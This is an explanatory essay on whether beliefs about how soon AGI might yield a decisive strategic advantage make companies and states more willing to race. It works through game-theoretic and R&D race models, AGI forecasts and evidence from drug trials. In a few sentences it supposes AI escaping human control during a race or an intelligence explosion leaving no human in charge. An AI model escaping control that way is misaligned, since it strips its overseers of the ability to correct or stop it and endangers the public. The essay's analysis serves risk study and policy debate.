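# How beliefs about the time to a decisive advantage affect willingness to race in AI

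## What does it mean to race for a decisive advantage, and what is the claim about timing?

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the thinking work that people do. Many writers call this a race, and some expect the winner to gain a lead so large that no rival could resist it. A common view holds that states and companies race for such a prize only when they expect it soon enough to matter to them. For example, a general does not fund a weapon that will be ready after the war, and a start-up with two years of cash does not pursue a product that takes ten years to build. Whether this view is true depends a good deal on what "race", "prize" and "soon enough" mean.

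### The prize

To race for a decisive advantage is to compete for a lead in technology and other strengths so large that its holder could take control of the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this lead a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might conquer nothing today. Domination can also require much more than the power to destroy. A state that can wreck its rival does not have a decisive advantage if the rival can still wreck it in return.

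Such an advantage comes from a gap between the leader and the next project. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives the usual size of that gap in some historical cases as a few months to a few years. That is not much. It becomes decisive only if capability climbs so steeply that a runner-up who is close behind on the calendar is far behind in power. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote a dissent for the same page, thought this unlikely. New technologies usually spread, since their inventors gain more by selling them widely, and a small group with better tools still does less research than the rest of the world. Christiano reckoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. (A firm spending a hundred times as much would need a hundredfold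 jump on the same arithmetic, which is less absurd.)

### The case for racing, and a doubt about it

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing in order to argue against it. They find that it rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not gets a decisive advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is already racing or will. They support the first assumption, about timing, with little more than the remark that many people would care less about AGI if it were far in the future. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

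They then treat the choice as a game between two actors. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| What happens | Payoff in the case for racing | After adding the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| I race, my rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither of us races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both of us race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| My rival races, I do not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because racing raises the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes control, misuse or a preventive war. They lower the value of racing alone because the winner may not get a decisive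 advantage.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense that racing no longer does better whatever the rival does. On their final numbers, racing ties if the rival holds back and does better if the rival races, so an actor with any doubt about its rival has a reason to race. The main change is that mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium too. Much therefore depends on what each side expects of the other, and the two authors argue that an actor who races makes its rival more likely to race.

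The leader in an AI race might not gain a decisive advantage. Perhaps no single step in capability is enough, and the leader would have to reach, say, level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. A lead that large is hard to keep. Followers can catch up more cheaply than leaders can advance, partly by training on the leader's outputs. Spies can also steal the model. On a five-level security scale, where the top level means holding off a determined and well-resourced state, observers generally placed AI companies at two or three. A state that thinks it is about to lose may sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Even an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and each generation quickly builds the next, may leave no human in charge of the result.

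Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim that any of this is conclusive. It is also more relevant to whether actors *should* race than to whether they will, because an actor that expects a decisive advantage has the same motive to race whether or not it is right.

### Three things people call racing

Racing means trying to be first by spending more, moving faster or taking more risk than one would without a rival. People use the word for three different behaviors: raising the budget, cutting safety work, and refusing a proposed pause.

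An actor can do one of these without the others, and beliefs about timing may affect them differently. Data centers and power plants take years to build, so a company that suddenly expects AGI in eighteen months cannot add much hardware by then, but it can shorten its safety tests next week. Refusing a pause has no effect until a pause is on offer, and a government may refuse simply because it does not trust the other side to comply. Speed also reduces safety even if nobody skips a test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before the next level replaces them.

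The phrase "than one would without a rival" is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what an actor would do without the rival. A firm that spends enormous sums because customers are paying for its product is not racing in this sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who count an actor as racing only if the goal of reaching AGI first is the main driver of its decisions about AI, denied in 2025 that an AGI race had begun. They cited low government investment in the most advanced systems, researchers who still moved freely between labs and countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. Spending alone might suggest the opposite. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, puts the AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300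 billion a year. That figure is compatible with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion, because it doesn't show why the companies are spending the money.

### The timing claim in three strengths

Call the period within which a payoff must arrive to be worth something to an actor its window. The claim about timing then comes in three versions:

- Necessity: an actor races only if it expects the payoff inside its window.
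- Likelihood: an actor is more likely to race if it expects the payoff inside its window, though it may race anyway.
- Intensity: the expected date has no bearing on whether an actor races, only on how much it spends and how much risk it takes once it does.

One well-documented exception is enough to refute the necessity version. Testing the likelihood version, which allows exceptions, requires comparing many actors or many decisions. None of the three versions implies that a near prize is sufficient to start a race, because an actor may lack the money or may find the technology too frightening to rush.

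A window can close for several reasons. A weapon has to be ready before a war ends to be of use in it. If a program has no results by the next budget, the people voting on it may want to spend the money on something else. An elected leader with a four-year term gets little credit for a success in year nine, and a company that cannot raise more money has to succeed before its cash runs out. Economists often replace this fixed cutoff with a discount rate, which reduces the value of a payoff a little more for each year of delay.

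A rival's expected date is a more unusual kind of window, because the gap between it and a state's own date can matter more than how far off either one is. Suppose two states both think AGI is twenty years away, and each suspects the other could get there in nineteen. Neither can relax, even with AGI that distant, since a decisive advantage that arrives a year after the rival's is worth very little.

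Because there are so many possible windows, anyone can explain any race after the fact by picking one that fits. A fair test requires choosing the window first, based on evidence other than the racing itself.

### What an actor expects

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over dates, although people usually quote only the median. Two officials might both give 2036 as their median date for AGI, but one is nearly certain it will come between 2034 and 2038, while the other spreads the probability from 2027 to 2070 and puts 15 percent on a date before 2030. If the chance to gain a decisive advantage ends in 2030, the first official has little reason to race, but the second sees a 15 percent chance of a prize worth almost any sacrifice.

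The date of AGI can also differ from the date of a decisive advantage. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. Productivity gains from electricity took two to four decades to show across manufacturing. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag may be shorter for AI. Experts also disagree about how long human-level AI would take to become far superhuman. Some expect weeks or months, while others expect a decade or more even after AI can do all AI research. So someone can consistently expect AGI in 2028 and a decisive advantage in 2040, or never. The timing claim concerns the date of the decisive advantage, unless AGI alone is valuable enough to race for.

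What actors say about timing may differ from what they believe. A chief executive talks about AGI to investors and recruits, and an official who wants a bigger budget has reason to describe the danger as near. Sarma and colleagues see two problems with inferring beliefs from spending instead. The firms that invest most are often the ones with the boldest forecasts, so their spending does not independently confirm those forecasts. A firm may also spend because falling behind would be catastrophic, whatever date it has in mind. Spending is even less suitable as evidence for the timing claim, because it is what the belief is supposed to explain. Evidence of the belief has to come from other sources, such as internal memos, sworn testimony or the terms of a contract.

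### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Published forecasts for AGI, or something near it, range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. Part of the spread comes from how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts, which published the survey's results, defines the term as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for any occupation, was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so it is hard to believe that researchers really expect the two to be 69 years apart.

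Newer forecasts still disagree. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median of 2050 for AGI. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must beat experts in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted AGI for 2027 without defining it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Sarma and colleagues note that the site's definition is less demanding than many others.

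The shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a stronger milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI progress. At that milestone, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team working without AI. They moved their forecasts earlier because the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up.

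METR also measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that more recent data pointed to a faster pace.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This record favors the shorter forecasts of AI capability, but it is much weaker evidence about when, or whether, anyone will gain a decisive advantage.

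Disagreement about timelines helps test the timing claim, since actors with different expectations may behave differently. Rapid revisions make the test harder. If a forecaster's estimate can move by more than a year in a single quarter, a decision made in January has to be matched with what the decision-maker believed in January.

### What would count for and against the claim

The clearest evidence would come from a case in which the expected date changes and little else does. If an actor slows down after learning that a decisive advantage is ten years further off, while its rival and its finances stay the same, that supports the claim. The support is stronger if the actor's own records give the delay as the reason. If an actor continues at full speed even though its own planners expect the advantage to fall outside every time period they care about, the necessity version of the claim is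 false.

Sarma and colleagues describe war games from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. That fits the likelihood version, but it is weak evidence because the participants didn't face the consequences of their advice.

Outside an exercise, other motives and constraints also affect how hard an actor races, and each should affect its behavior differently. An actor driven by fear of a competitor should respond more to news about the competitor than to news about when AGI will arrive. One driven by interim returns, the money or power it earns along the way, should race harder when its sales rise. One that has run out of chips or credit may come to expect AGI much sooner but spend no more than before, which would wrongly look like evidence against the timing claim. And an actor afraid of the technology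 itself might slow down because it expects AGI sooner.

Spending can also influence beliefs about timelines. A company that triples its computing power has good reason to expect AGI sooner than it did before, so short timelines and heavy spending will tend to occur together even when the spending came first.

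## How far off can a prize be before racing for it stops paying?

The further off a prize is, the less it is worth today and the more an actor spends before winning it. An actor who knows the date in advance can easily calculate how far off the prize can be before racing stops paying. If nobody knows the date, the answer depends largely on when the costs are due, and in some races the discount rate doesn't affect whether to enter.

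### The longest wait worth accepting

The present value of a future payoff is the sum an actor would accept today in its place. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, applied continuously, a payoff of 1,000 in ten years is worth 368 now, and the same payoff in thirty years is worth 50. A payoff V received in T years has a present value of V × e^(−rT), where r is the annual discount rate and e is about 2.718.

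Suppose an actor will win V with probability q at a known date T, and must spend k a year until then. The expected prize is worth qV × e^(−rT) today. The spending is worth k × (1 − e^(−rT))/r, which is less than k × T because later bills shrink too. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the longest wait worth accepting:

T* = (1/r) × ln(1 + rqV/k)

Suppose V is 1,000, q is 0.5 and k is 20 a year. The expected prize is then 500, or 25 years of spending. An actor that did not discount would race for a prize up to 25 years away. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the limit falls to 12.5 years, where the expected prize and the total spending are each worth about 143 today.

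| Discount rate | Longest wait, V = 1,000 | Longest wait, V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | 52 years |
| 10% | 12.5 years | 33 years |
| 20% | 9 years | 20 years |

At a 10 percent discount rate, making the prize ten times larger lengthens the window from 12.5 years to only about 33. Each year of waiting reduces the prize's value by the same proportion, so each tenfold increase adds a roughly fixed number of years. Another tenfold increase, to 100,000, would extend the window to 55 years.

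Still, 33 years is long enough for an actor that values a decisive advantage at 10,000 on this scale, and expects it soon after AGI, to find racing worthwhile even if it accepts the forecasting panel's median of 2050. The necessity version of the timing claim holds in this arithmetic, because racing is a net loss beyond T*. But for a large enough prize, T* may lie beyond most people's forecasts.

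Companies' actual discount rates are in the middle of the table's range. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites a 1995 survey in which chief executives of Fortune 1000 companies reported an average rate of 12.2 percent. In slides for *Sticky Discount Rates*, Fukui, Gormsen and Huber quote calls with analysts in which the software firm Intuit said it required a 15 percent return in 2014 and the packaging firm Ball said it was using 9 percent in 2015. With a prize of 1,000, the window is about 10 years at Intuit's rate and 13 at Ball's.

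Doubt about the prize can matter more than a difference in patience of that size. At 10 percent, cutting q from 0.5 to 0.25 shortens the window from 12.5 years to 8.

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected discount rates from large companies' conference calls and found that a firm that raises its rate invests less the following year. Most firms change their rate less than once in five years, so if a company suddenly spends more on a distant project, a change in its official discount rate is probably not the reason.

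### When nobody knows the date

A research team rarely knows when it will succeed. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays a lump sum F at the start for an arrival rate h, a constant chance per year of success. With h = 0.05, a firm working alone would wait 20 years on average. Its rivals have a combined arrival rate H, and whoever succeeds first takes the whole prize.

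To value such a race, take any later moment t. The chance that nobody has won by then is e^(−(h + H)t). The firm's chance of winning in the next instant is proportional to h, and a win at that moment is worth V × e^(−rt) today. Adding up over all moments gives an expected prize of hV/(r + h + H), so entry pays if

hV/(r + h + H) > F

The discount rate and the rivals' arrival rate are added together in the denominator, so a discount rate of 10 percent lowers the value of entering exactly as much as one more rival with an arrival rate of 0.10 would.

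Suppose the prize V is worth 1,000 and the arrival rates h and H are both 0.05. Entry is then worth 333 at a discount rate of 5 percent, 250 at 10 percent and 167 at 20 percent, so a firm with a start-up cost of 300 enters only at 5 percent. Halving everyone's arrival rate moves the prize further off and, at a discount rate of 10 percent, lowers the value of entry from 250 to 167. With no discounting, the value would stay at 500, because the firm would still win half the time and the delay wouldn't make the prize worth less to it.

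Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed when the firms pay. In their version a firm pays a running cost c until somebody wins. Leaving aside any start-up cost, the race is worth

(hV − c)/(r + h + H)

The denominator is always positive, so entry pays whenever hV exceeds c, whatever the discount rate. If a year's work costs 20 and gives the firm a 3 percent chance of winning 1,000, it has an expected value of 30, and the firm should pay for it. If the firm fails, it can make the same bet next year. A very impatient firm gains less from entering than a patient one, but both gain.

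The average wait in that example, with no rivals, is 33 years. If the firm knew it would win in exactly 33 years, racing would lose money at a 10 percent discount rate, since the prize would be worth 36 today and the costs 193. With a constant arrival rate, the prize is worth 231 today and the costs 154, because the firm may win early, when the prize is discounted less, and winning early also ends the spending sooner.

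Discounting generally deters entry only when costs come well before the prize. This is the case in Loury's race, where a firm pays everything on the first day, and for an actor that knows the prize's date and pays for years during which it cannot win. In Lee and Wilde's race, each year's spending gives a firm a chance of winning that same year, so discounting reduces the cost and the benefit together.

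Real programs have both up-front and running costs. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) sketches a combined model in which a firm builds laboratories at the outset and then pays researchers until someone succeeds. With a start-up cost, the discount rate again affects whether a firm enters. In the example with a 3 percent yearly chance, the race is worth 125 at a discount rate of 5 percent, 77 at 10 percent and 43 at 20 percent. A firm that first had to build a laboratory for 100 would, of these rates, enter only at 5 percent. An AI company that must build its own data center is in a similar position, while one that rents chips by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's firm.

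The timing of costs also affects how hard firms race once they have entered. Vickers solves Lee and Wilde's race for a running cost that rises with the square of effort, and the solution implies that less patient firms try harder. Winning ends the race, so the winner gives up the value of still being in it. Impatience lowers that value, which makes winning now more attractive. When firms instead pay the whole cost at the start, the same calculation implies that less patient firms invest less.

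In a recent model of AI companies with no up-front cost, discounting again favors speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger of catastrophe before a racing lab would accept it. In the main example, the delay would have to cut cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by 8.3 percentage points. Discounting directly accounts for only 0.25 of those points, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5. Gan chose the strength of that competition to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the split illustrates a mechanism and doesn't measure anything about real labs.

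Even the effect of extra rivals depends on when firms pay. As the number of firms grows, each firm spends less in Loury's model but spends at a higher rate in Lee and Wilde's. Vickers warns against treating these results as direct opposites. A firm can spend more per year and still spend less in total, because the race ends sooner with more firms.

One reason for caution about Lee and Wilde's result is that the prize may be a stream of income, as it is in Loury's paper. An income of v a year forever is worth v/r on the day of the win, where r is the firm's discount rate, so an impatient firm values the prize less and may stay out even if it pays as it goes. But this reduction is the same whether the win comes next year or in thirty years, so it doesn't make distance a deterrent.

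People may also dislike not knowing the date. Standard discounting implies that anyone offered a fixed prize should prefer a random date to a known date equal to its average, for the same reason that the uncertain 33-year race was worth entering. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues tested this with real incentives in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (2020) and found that almost all their subjects violated it. Officials and executives may have the same dislike, and if so, they would stay out of some races that are worth entering under the formula.

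The most serious problem with assuming a constant arrival rate is that the prize never gets any closer. Vickers notes that if nobody wins this year, next year's race is an exact copy of this year's. That may be a fair description of a search for a lucky discovery, but it doesn't fit a program with stages to complete, where ten years of work must come before the prize.

### When the prize expires

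The difference between a search and a staged program matters most when there is a hard deadline. Suppose a prize of 1,000 becomes worthless after five years, and two projects each have a median completion date ten years away. One is a search with a constant arrival rate, which has a 29 percent chance of succeeding within five years. The other is a staged program whose completion date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years, which has a 0.6 percent chance.

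If each team spends 20 a year, five years of work cost at most 100. Ignoring discounting, the search returns 293 on average and the construction project about 6. The search would be worth funding for any prize above about 290, while the construction project would need a prize of about 16,000. Knowing only that both teams expected success in about ten years would not be enough to predict which of them would race.

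A deadline can also lead a team to take more risk, which is one of the things people mean by racing. *Distributional Competition* (2026) models a patent race in which each firm chooses the whole distribution of dates on which its breakthrough might come. A team with five years left might choose a shortcut that has a 15 percent chance of working in time and otherwise fails completely. On the numbers above, the shortcut is worth 150, far more than the construction project, even though the construction project would almost certainly succeed eventually.

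The effect of a deadline also depends on when firms pay their costs. *Tournaments with a Standard (2024)* considers a version of Loury's race in which an innovation earns nothing after a set date. With a five-year limit, the entry worth 250 in the earlier example is worth only 158, so a firm facing a start-up bill of 200 would now stay out. The same limit would never keep a firm out of Lee and Wilde's race, because each year before the deadline is still worth what it costs. The limit may even raise effort. Vickers analyzes economist Jennifer Reinganum's model of a race that ends on a fixed "Doomsday", and says effort rises over time partly because that day is approaching.

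Cancer research offers a real-world test of a deadline with large early costs. In the United States, a patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before they begin clinical trials. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) models a company that pays for its trials up front and earns monopoly profits from the drug's launch until the patent expires. If the trials outlast the patent, the company earns nothing from a drug that others can copy.

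Trials take longer for patients who live longer, because regulators usually want evidence that a drug improves survival. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials. A private company funded a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, funded an 18-year trial in patients with early cancer. If a 20-year patent starts when the trial does, a company would have 17 years of protected sales after the short trial and 2 after the long one. Discounted at 10 percent a year to the start of the trial, the 2 years of sales are worth about a twentieth as much as the 17.

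Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, those with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials. This could be because early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities. But for some cancers, regulators accept evidence other than survival, so trials don't have to run longer when patients live longer. Budish and colleagues found no such decline for those cancers. They also found that the decline was steeper for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones.

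This is good evidence that a long wait reduces investment, and reduces it more for companies than for governments. Budish and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether impatience or the patent deadline is responsible. It also fits the likelihood and intensity versions of the timing claim better than the necessity version, because localized cancers, with a five-year survival rate of about 70 percent, still had just over 6,000 trials, compared with nearly 12,000 for cancers that had spread.

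### Starting now or starting later

Starting now has to be better than both starting later and never starting, so an actor can be right to wait even if the race is worth entering.

In the earlier example of an actor with a known date, the prize is 1,000, the odds are even, costs are 20 a year and the discount rate is 10 percent. If the work takes eight years no matter when it begins, starting today is worth 115 and starting next year is worth 104, so discounting alone is a reason to hurry. Waiting a year makes sense only if it raises the project's value by more than about 10 percent, perhaps because chips get cheaper or the actor learns whether the idea works.

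If the date depends on something outside the actor's control, the answer can be very different. Suppose the prize cannot arrive for twelve years, and only the last four years of work contribute to winning it. Starting now is worth 11, barely above zero, while starting in year eight is worth 121. An actor that holds back for eight years in this case hasn't lost interest in the prize, so its low spending today is weak evidence that it would refuse to race later. (All this assumes that the prize will still be there. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, a model of the race to AGI, implies that waiting is worth less when the winner takes everything.)

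Some actors put off a project even when starting now is best. This can result from present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately over everything that happens later. Present bias reduces the value of all future prizes by the same large proportion, whether they are two years away or twenty, while a high discount rate reduces a prize's value more the longer the wait.

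Suppose a program costs 100 today and its prize has a present value of 120. An actor that counts everything after today at 70 percent values the prize at 84 and declines. Starting next year looks attractive, because the markdown then applies to both the cost and the prize. The actor plans to start then, but when the time comes it makes the same calculation and postpones again. Moving the prize closer might not help much, even though from outside the actor looks like one that thinks the prize is too far off. An observer can tell the difference by looking at the actor's plans, since a present-biased actor keeps scheduling work that it never begins.

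A short term of office works more like a deadline. Suppose a leader starting a four-year term cares only about successes that come while in office. If the median time to success is ten years, the search has a 24 percent chance of succeeding in time and the construction project has about a 0.1 percent chance. If the leader also has even odds of winning a second term, the chances of success while in office rise to 33 percent for the search and 8 percent for the construction project. Elections should therefore discourage staged programs more than open-ended searches.

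A distant prize may not discourage racing very much if most of the spending also comes late. A leader who can announce a program this year and leave most of the spending to a successor gives up little by starting it, however distant the prize.

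## Do models of AI races predict less racing when the prize is far off?

In two models of AI races that treat the distance to the prize as a main variable, a more distant prize makes the money earned along the way matter more. This encourages restraint if restraint earns more along the way, but sometimes faster or riskier behavior does.

### A race with a fixed number of steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers that must complete W steps to win a prize B. Each round also has a market worth b, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. Safe developers pay a cost c per round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip that cost and move at a higher speed s, so they finish in W/s rounds. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. It may also get caught in any round and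 earn nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round, without discounting. A race is "early" if the prize averaged over the rounds (B/W) is far above the market benefit per round (b), and "late" if it is far below. In a late race, the market along the way is therefore worth far more in total than the prize (bW is far above B).

In their main example, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000. With a disaster risk of 0.6 and a 10 percent chance of getting caught each round, the model gives these payoffs per round:

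| What happens | 100 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| I am unsafe, my rival is safe | 60.9 | 0.87 |
| Both of us are safe | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Both of us are unsafe | 30.8 | 0.80 |
| My rival is unsafe, I am safe | 0.8 | 0.84 |

With 100 steps, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Safety becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, when there are a million steps. On these numbers, mutual safety becomes an equilibrium at about 7,400 steps, and mutual corner-cutting remains an equilibrium until about 62,500. Between those two points, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

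The prize hardly matters in the long race. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns about 2.2 a round from the market, more than twice what it would earn if both were safe, but a 60 percent chance of losing everything brings its average down to 0.87. Distance alone doesn't make a developer careful, because if the disaster risk were below about 54 percent, it would gain by being unsafe against a rival that was always safe, even with a million steps to go.

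Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than working all this out themselves. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. At a disaster risk of 0.6, the unsafe developers take over in the early race, and the safe and conditional ones do in the late race.

### How much danger it takes to stop corner-cutting

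In an early race, the prize is so large that the market income and the cost of safety can be ignored. Two safe developers then get B/(2W) each per round, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). The safe pair does better if

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Whether safe behavior spreads is a separate matter. For that, Han and colleagues add up what each type earns against both kinds of opponent. A safe developer gets B/(2W) against another safe one and no share of the prize against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets sB/W against a safe one and half as much against an unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster. Safe behavior has the larger total if

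p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk is below 0.33, developers do best when everyone is unsafe, and unsafe behavior spreads. Above 0.78, they do best when everyone is safe, and safe behavior spreads. Between the two, everyone would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe behavior still spreads because developers copy the most successful among them. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, since a single unsafe developer can beat the rest to the prize.

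These thresholds depend on counting payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, and the formula counts that as a larger prize, as if another equally valuable race would follow immediately. An actor can probably win a decisive advantage only once, so total payoffs seem more suitable. With total payoffs, two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones and only add the risk of disaster. The thresholds then fall to 0 and 0.67, which widens the range in which competition hurts the developers.

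### Why the late race might call for more risk

Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage unsafe development in some races where the prize is far off. If nobody ever gets caught and the disaster risk is 0.4, a population of unsafe developers earns an average of 1.2 a round, and a population of safe ones earns 1.0. The two would earn the same at a risk of 0.5. But conditional developers, who punish unsafe rivals by copying them, displace unsafe ones at any risk above 0.25, so at 0.4 the population settles on safety even though its members would earn more if they were all unsafe.

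Monitoring can have the same effect. If unsafe developers are caught half the time, safe behavior spreads even when there is no risk of disaster, although developers would earn more if they were all unsafe at any risk up to 0.33. Han and colleagues would reduce monitoring in such a case. They describe unsafe behavior here as speedy innovation, but speed doesn't appear in the late-race formula for what is best for the group, so the gain comes entirely from not paying for safety.

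This is weak support for taking more risk with AGI. The model measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so harm to anyone else doesn't count. Its payoff table also leaves out the disaster risk for a conditional developer that has switched to unsafe work. If that developer faced the same risk as its rival, conditional developers would displace unsafe ones only where safety is also better for the group. Han and colleagues get the same result in an extension where a disaster wipes out both developers. The case for less monitoring doesn't depend on the missing disaster risk, but it still leaves out harm to the public.

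### A race with a random end

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated program. B and c have new meanings here. The first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerated, both also lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war. If both choose the same program, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x.

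Suppose x is 0.3, A is 100, B is 20 and c is 10. If the countries choose only once, the payoffs are:

| What happens | My expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I accelerate, my rival does not | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 |
| Neither of us accelerates | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 |
| Both of us accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 |
| My rival accelerates, I do not | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.7. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 16 in the example. This is more than the cost of 10, so each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if neither accelerated. If the cost were 20, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium too.

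To add time, Abraham and colleagues let the countries invest round after round. AGI arrives in each round with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't arrive, each country collects an interim return: C if neither accelerates, D if both do, F for accelerating alone and E for holding back alone. Suppose first that each country sticks to one speed until AGI arrives. With u for its payoff at that point and v for its interim return, the value q of the whole race is

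q = (1 − p)u + p(v + q)

which gives q = u + v × p/(1 − p). The fraction p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds that pass before the one in which AGI arrives. Restraint is an equilibrium if holding back is worth more than accelerating alone:

0.5A + 0.5B + C × p/(1 − p) > (1 − x)A + xB − c + F × p/(1 − p)

or, after rearranging,

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the example, accelerating alone gains 6 when AGI arrives. Suppose it also costs 1 in every earlier round because the extra spending exceeds the extra revenue by that amount (C − F = 1). Restraint then holds only if more than six of these rounds pass, on average, before AGI arrives. The chance of AGI in each round must therefore be below 1/7, which means an average wait of more than seven rounds, counting the round in which it arrives.

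A country has more reason to accelerate if its rival is already accelerating. It then gains 16 by accelerating, since it loses 10 either way. If it still loses 1 for each round it accelerates, accelerating is worthwhile unless the average wait exceeds 17 rounds. So both countries accelerate if they expect AGI within seven rounds, and neither does if they expect it after more than 17. In between, they can both keep accelerating or both keep holding back. The race with fixed steps has the same three ranges.

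### When speed pays along the way

The result reverses if a country earns more by accelerating even before AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating alone earns a country 1 more per round instead of costing it 1, so F is above C. Then C − F is −1, while the left side of the condition stays positive however small the chance of AGI becomes, so no wait is long enough to produce restraint. A longer wait instead increases the advantage of accelerating over holding back, from 12 if the average wait is seven rounds to 105 if it is a hundred.

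A later date can even cause a race. Suppose F is again 1 above C but the shared cost c is 20, so that accelerating alone loses 4 when AGI arrives. Restraint then holds only if the average wait is under five rounds, because over a longer wait the extra income from accelerating adds up to more than the loss.

Abraham and colleagues let the interim returns take any value, so their model doesn't show which case is realistic. Buying more chips than customers will pay for lowers F, and selling a better model sooner raises it. The necessity version of the timing claim therefore fails in theory for any actor whose faster program pays for itself, because that actor will accelerate no matter when it expects the prize. The likelihood version, that a distant prize makes acceleration less likely, holds only if acceleration loses money in the meantime or if something else, such as the threat of retaliation,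 makes it unprofitable.

### Known endings and open ones

In the models so far, each country chooses a speed once and keeps it. If the countries can respond to each other, one can hold back as long as its rival does too, but this may not work if both know when the race will end.

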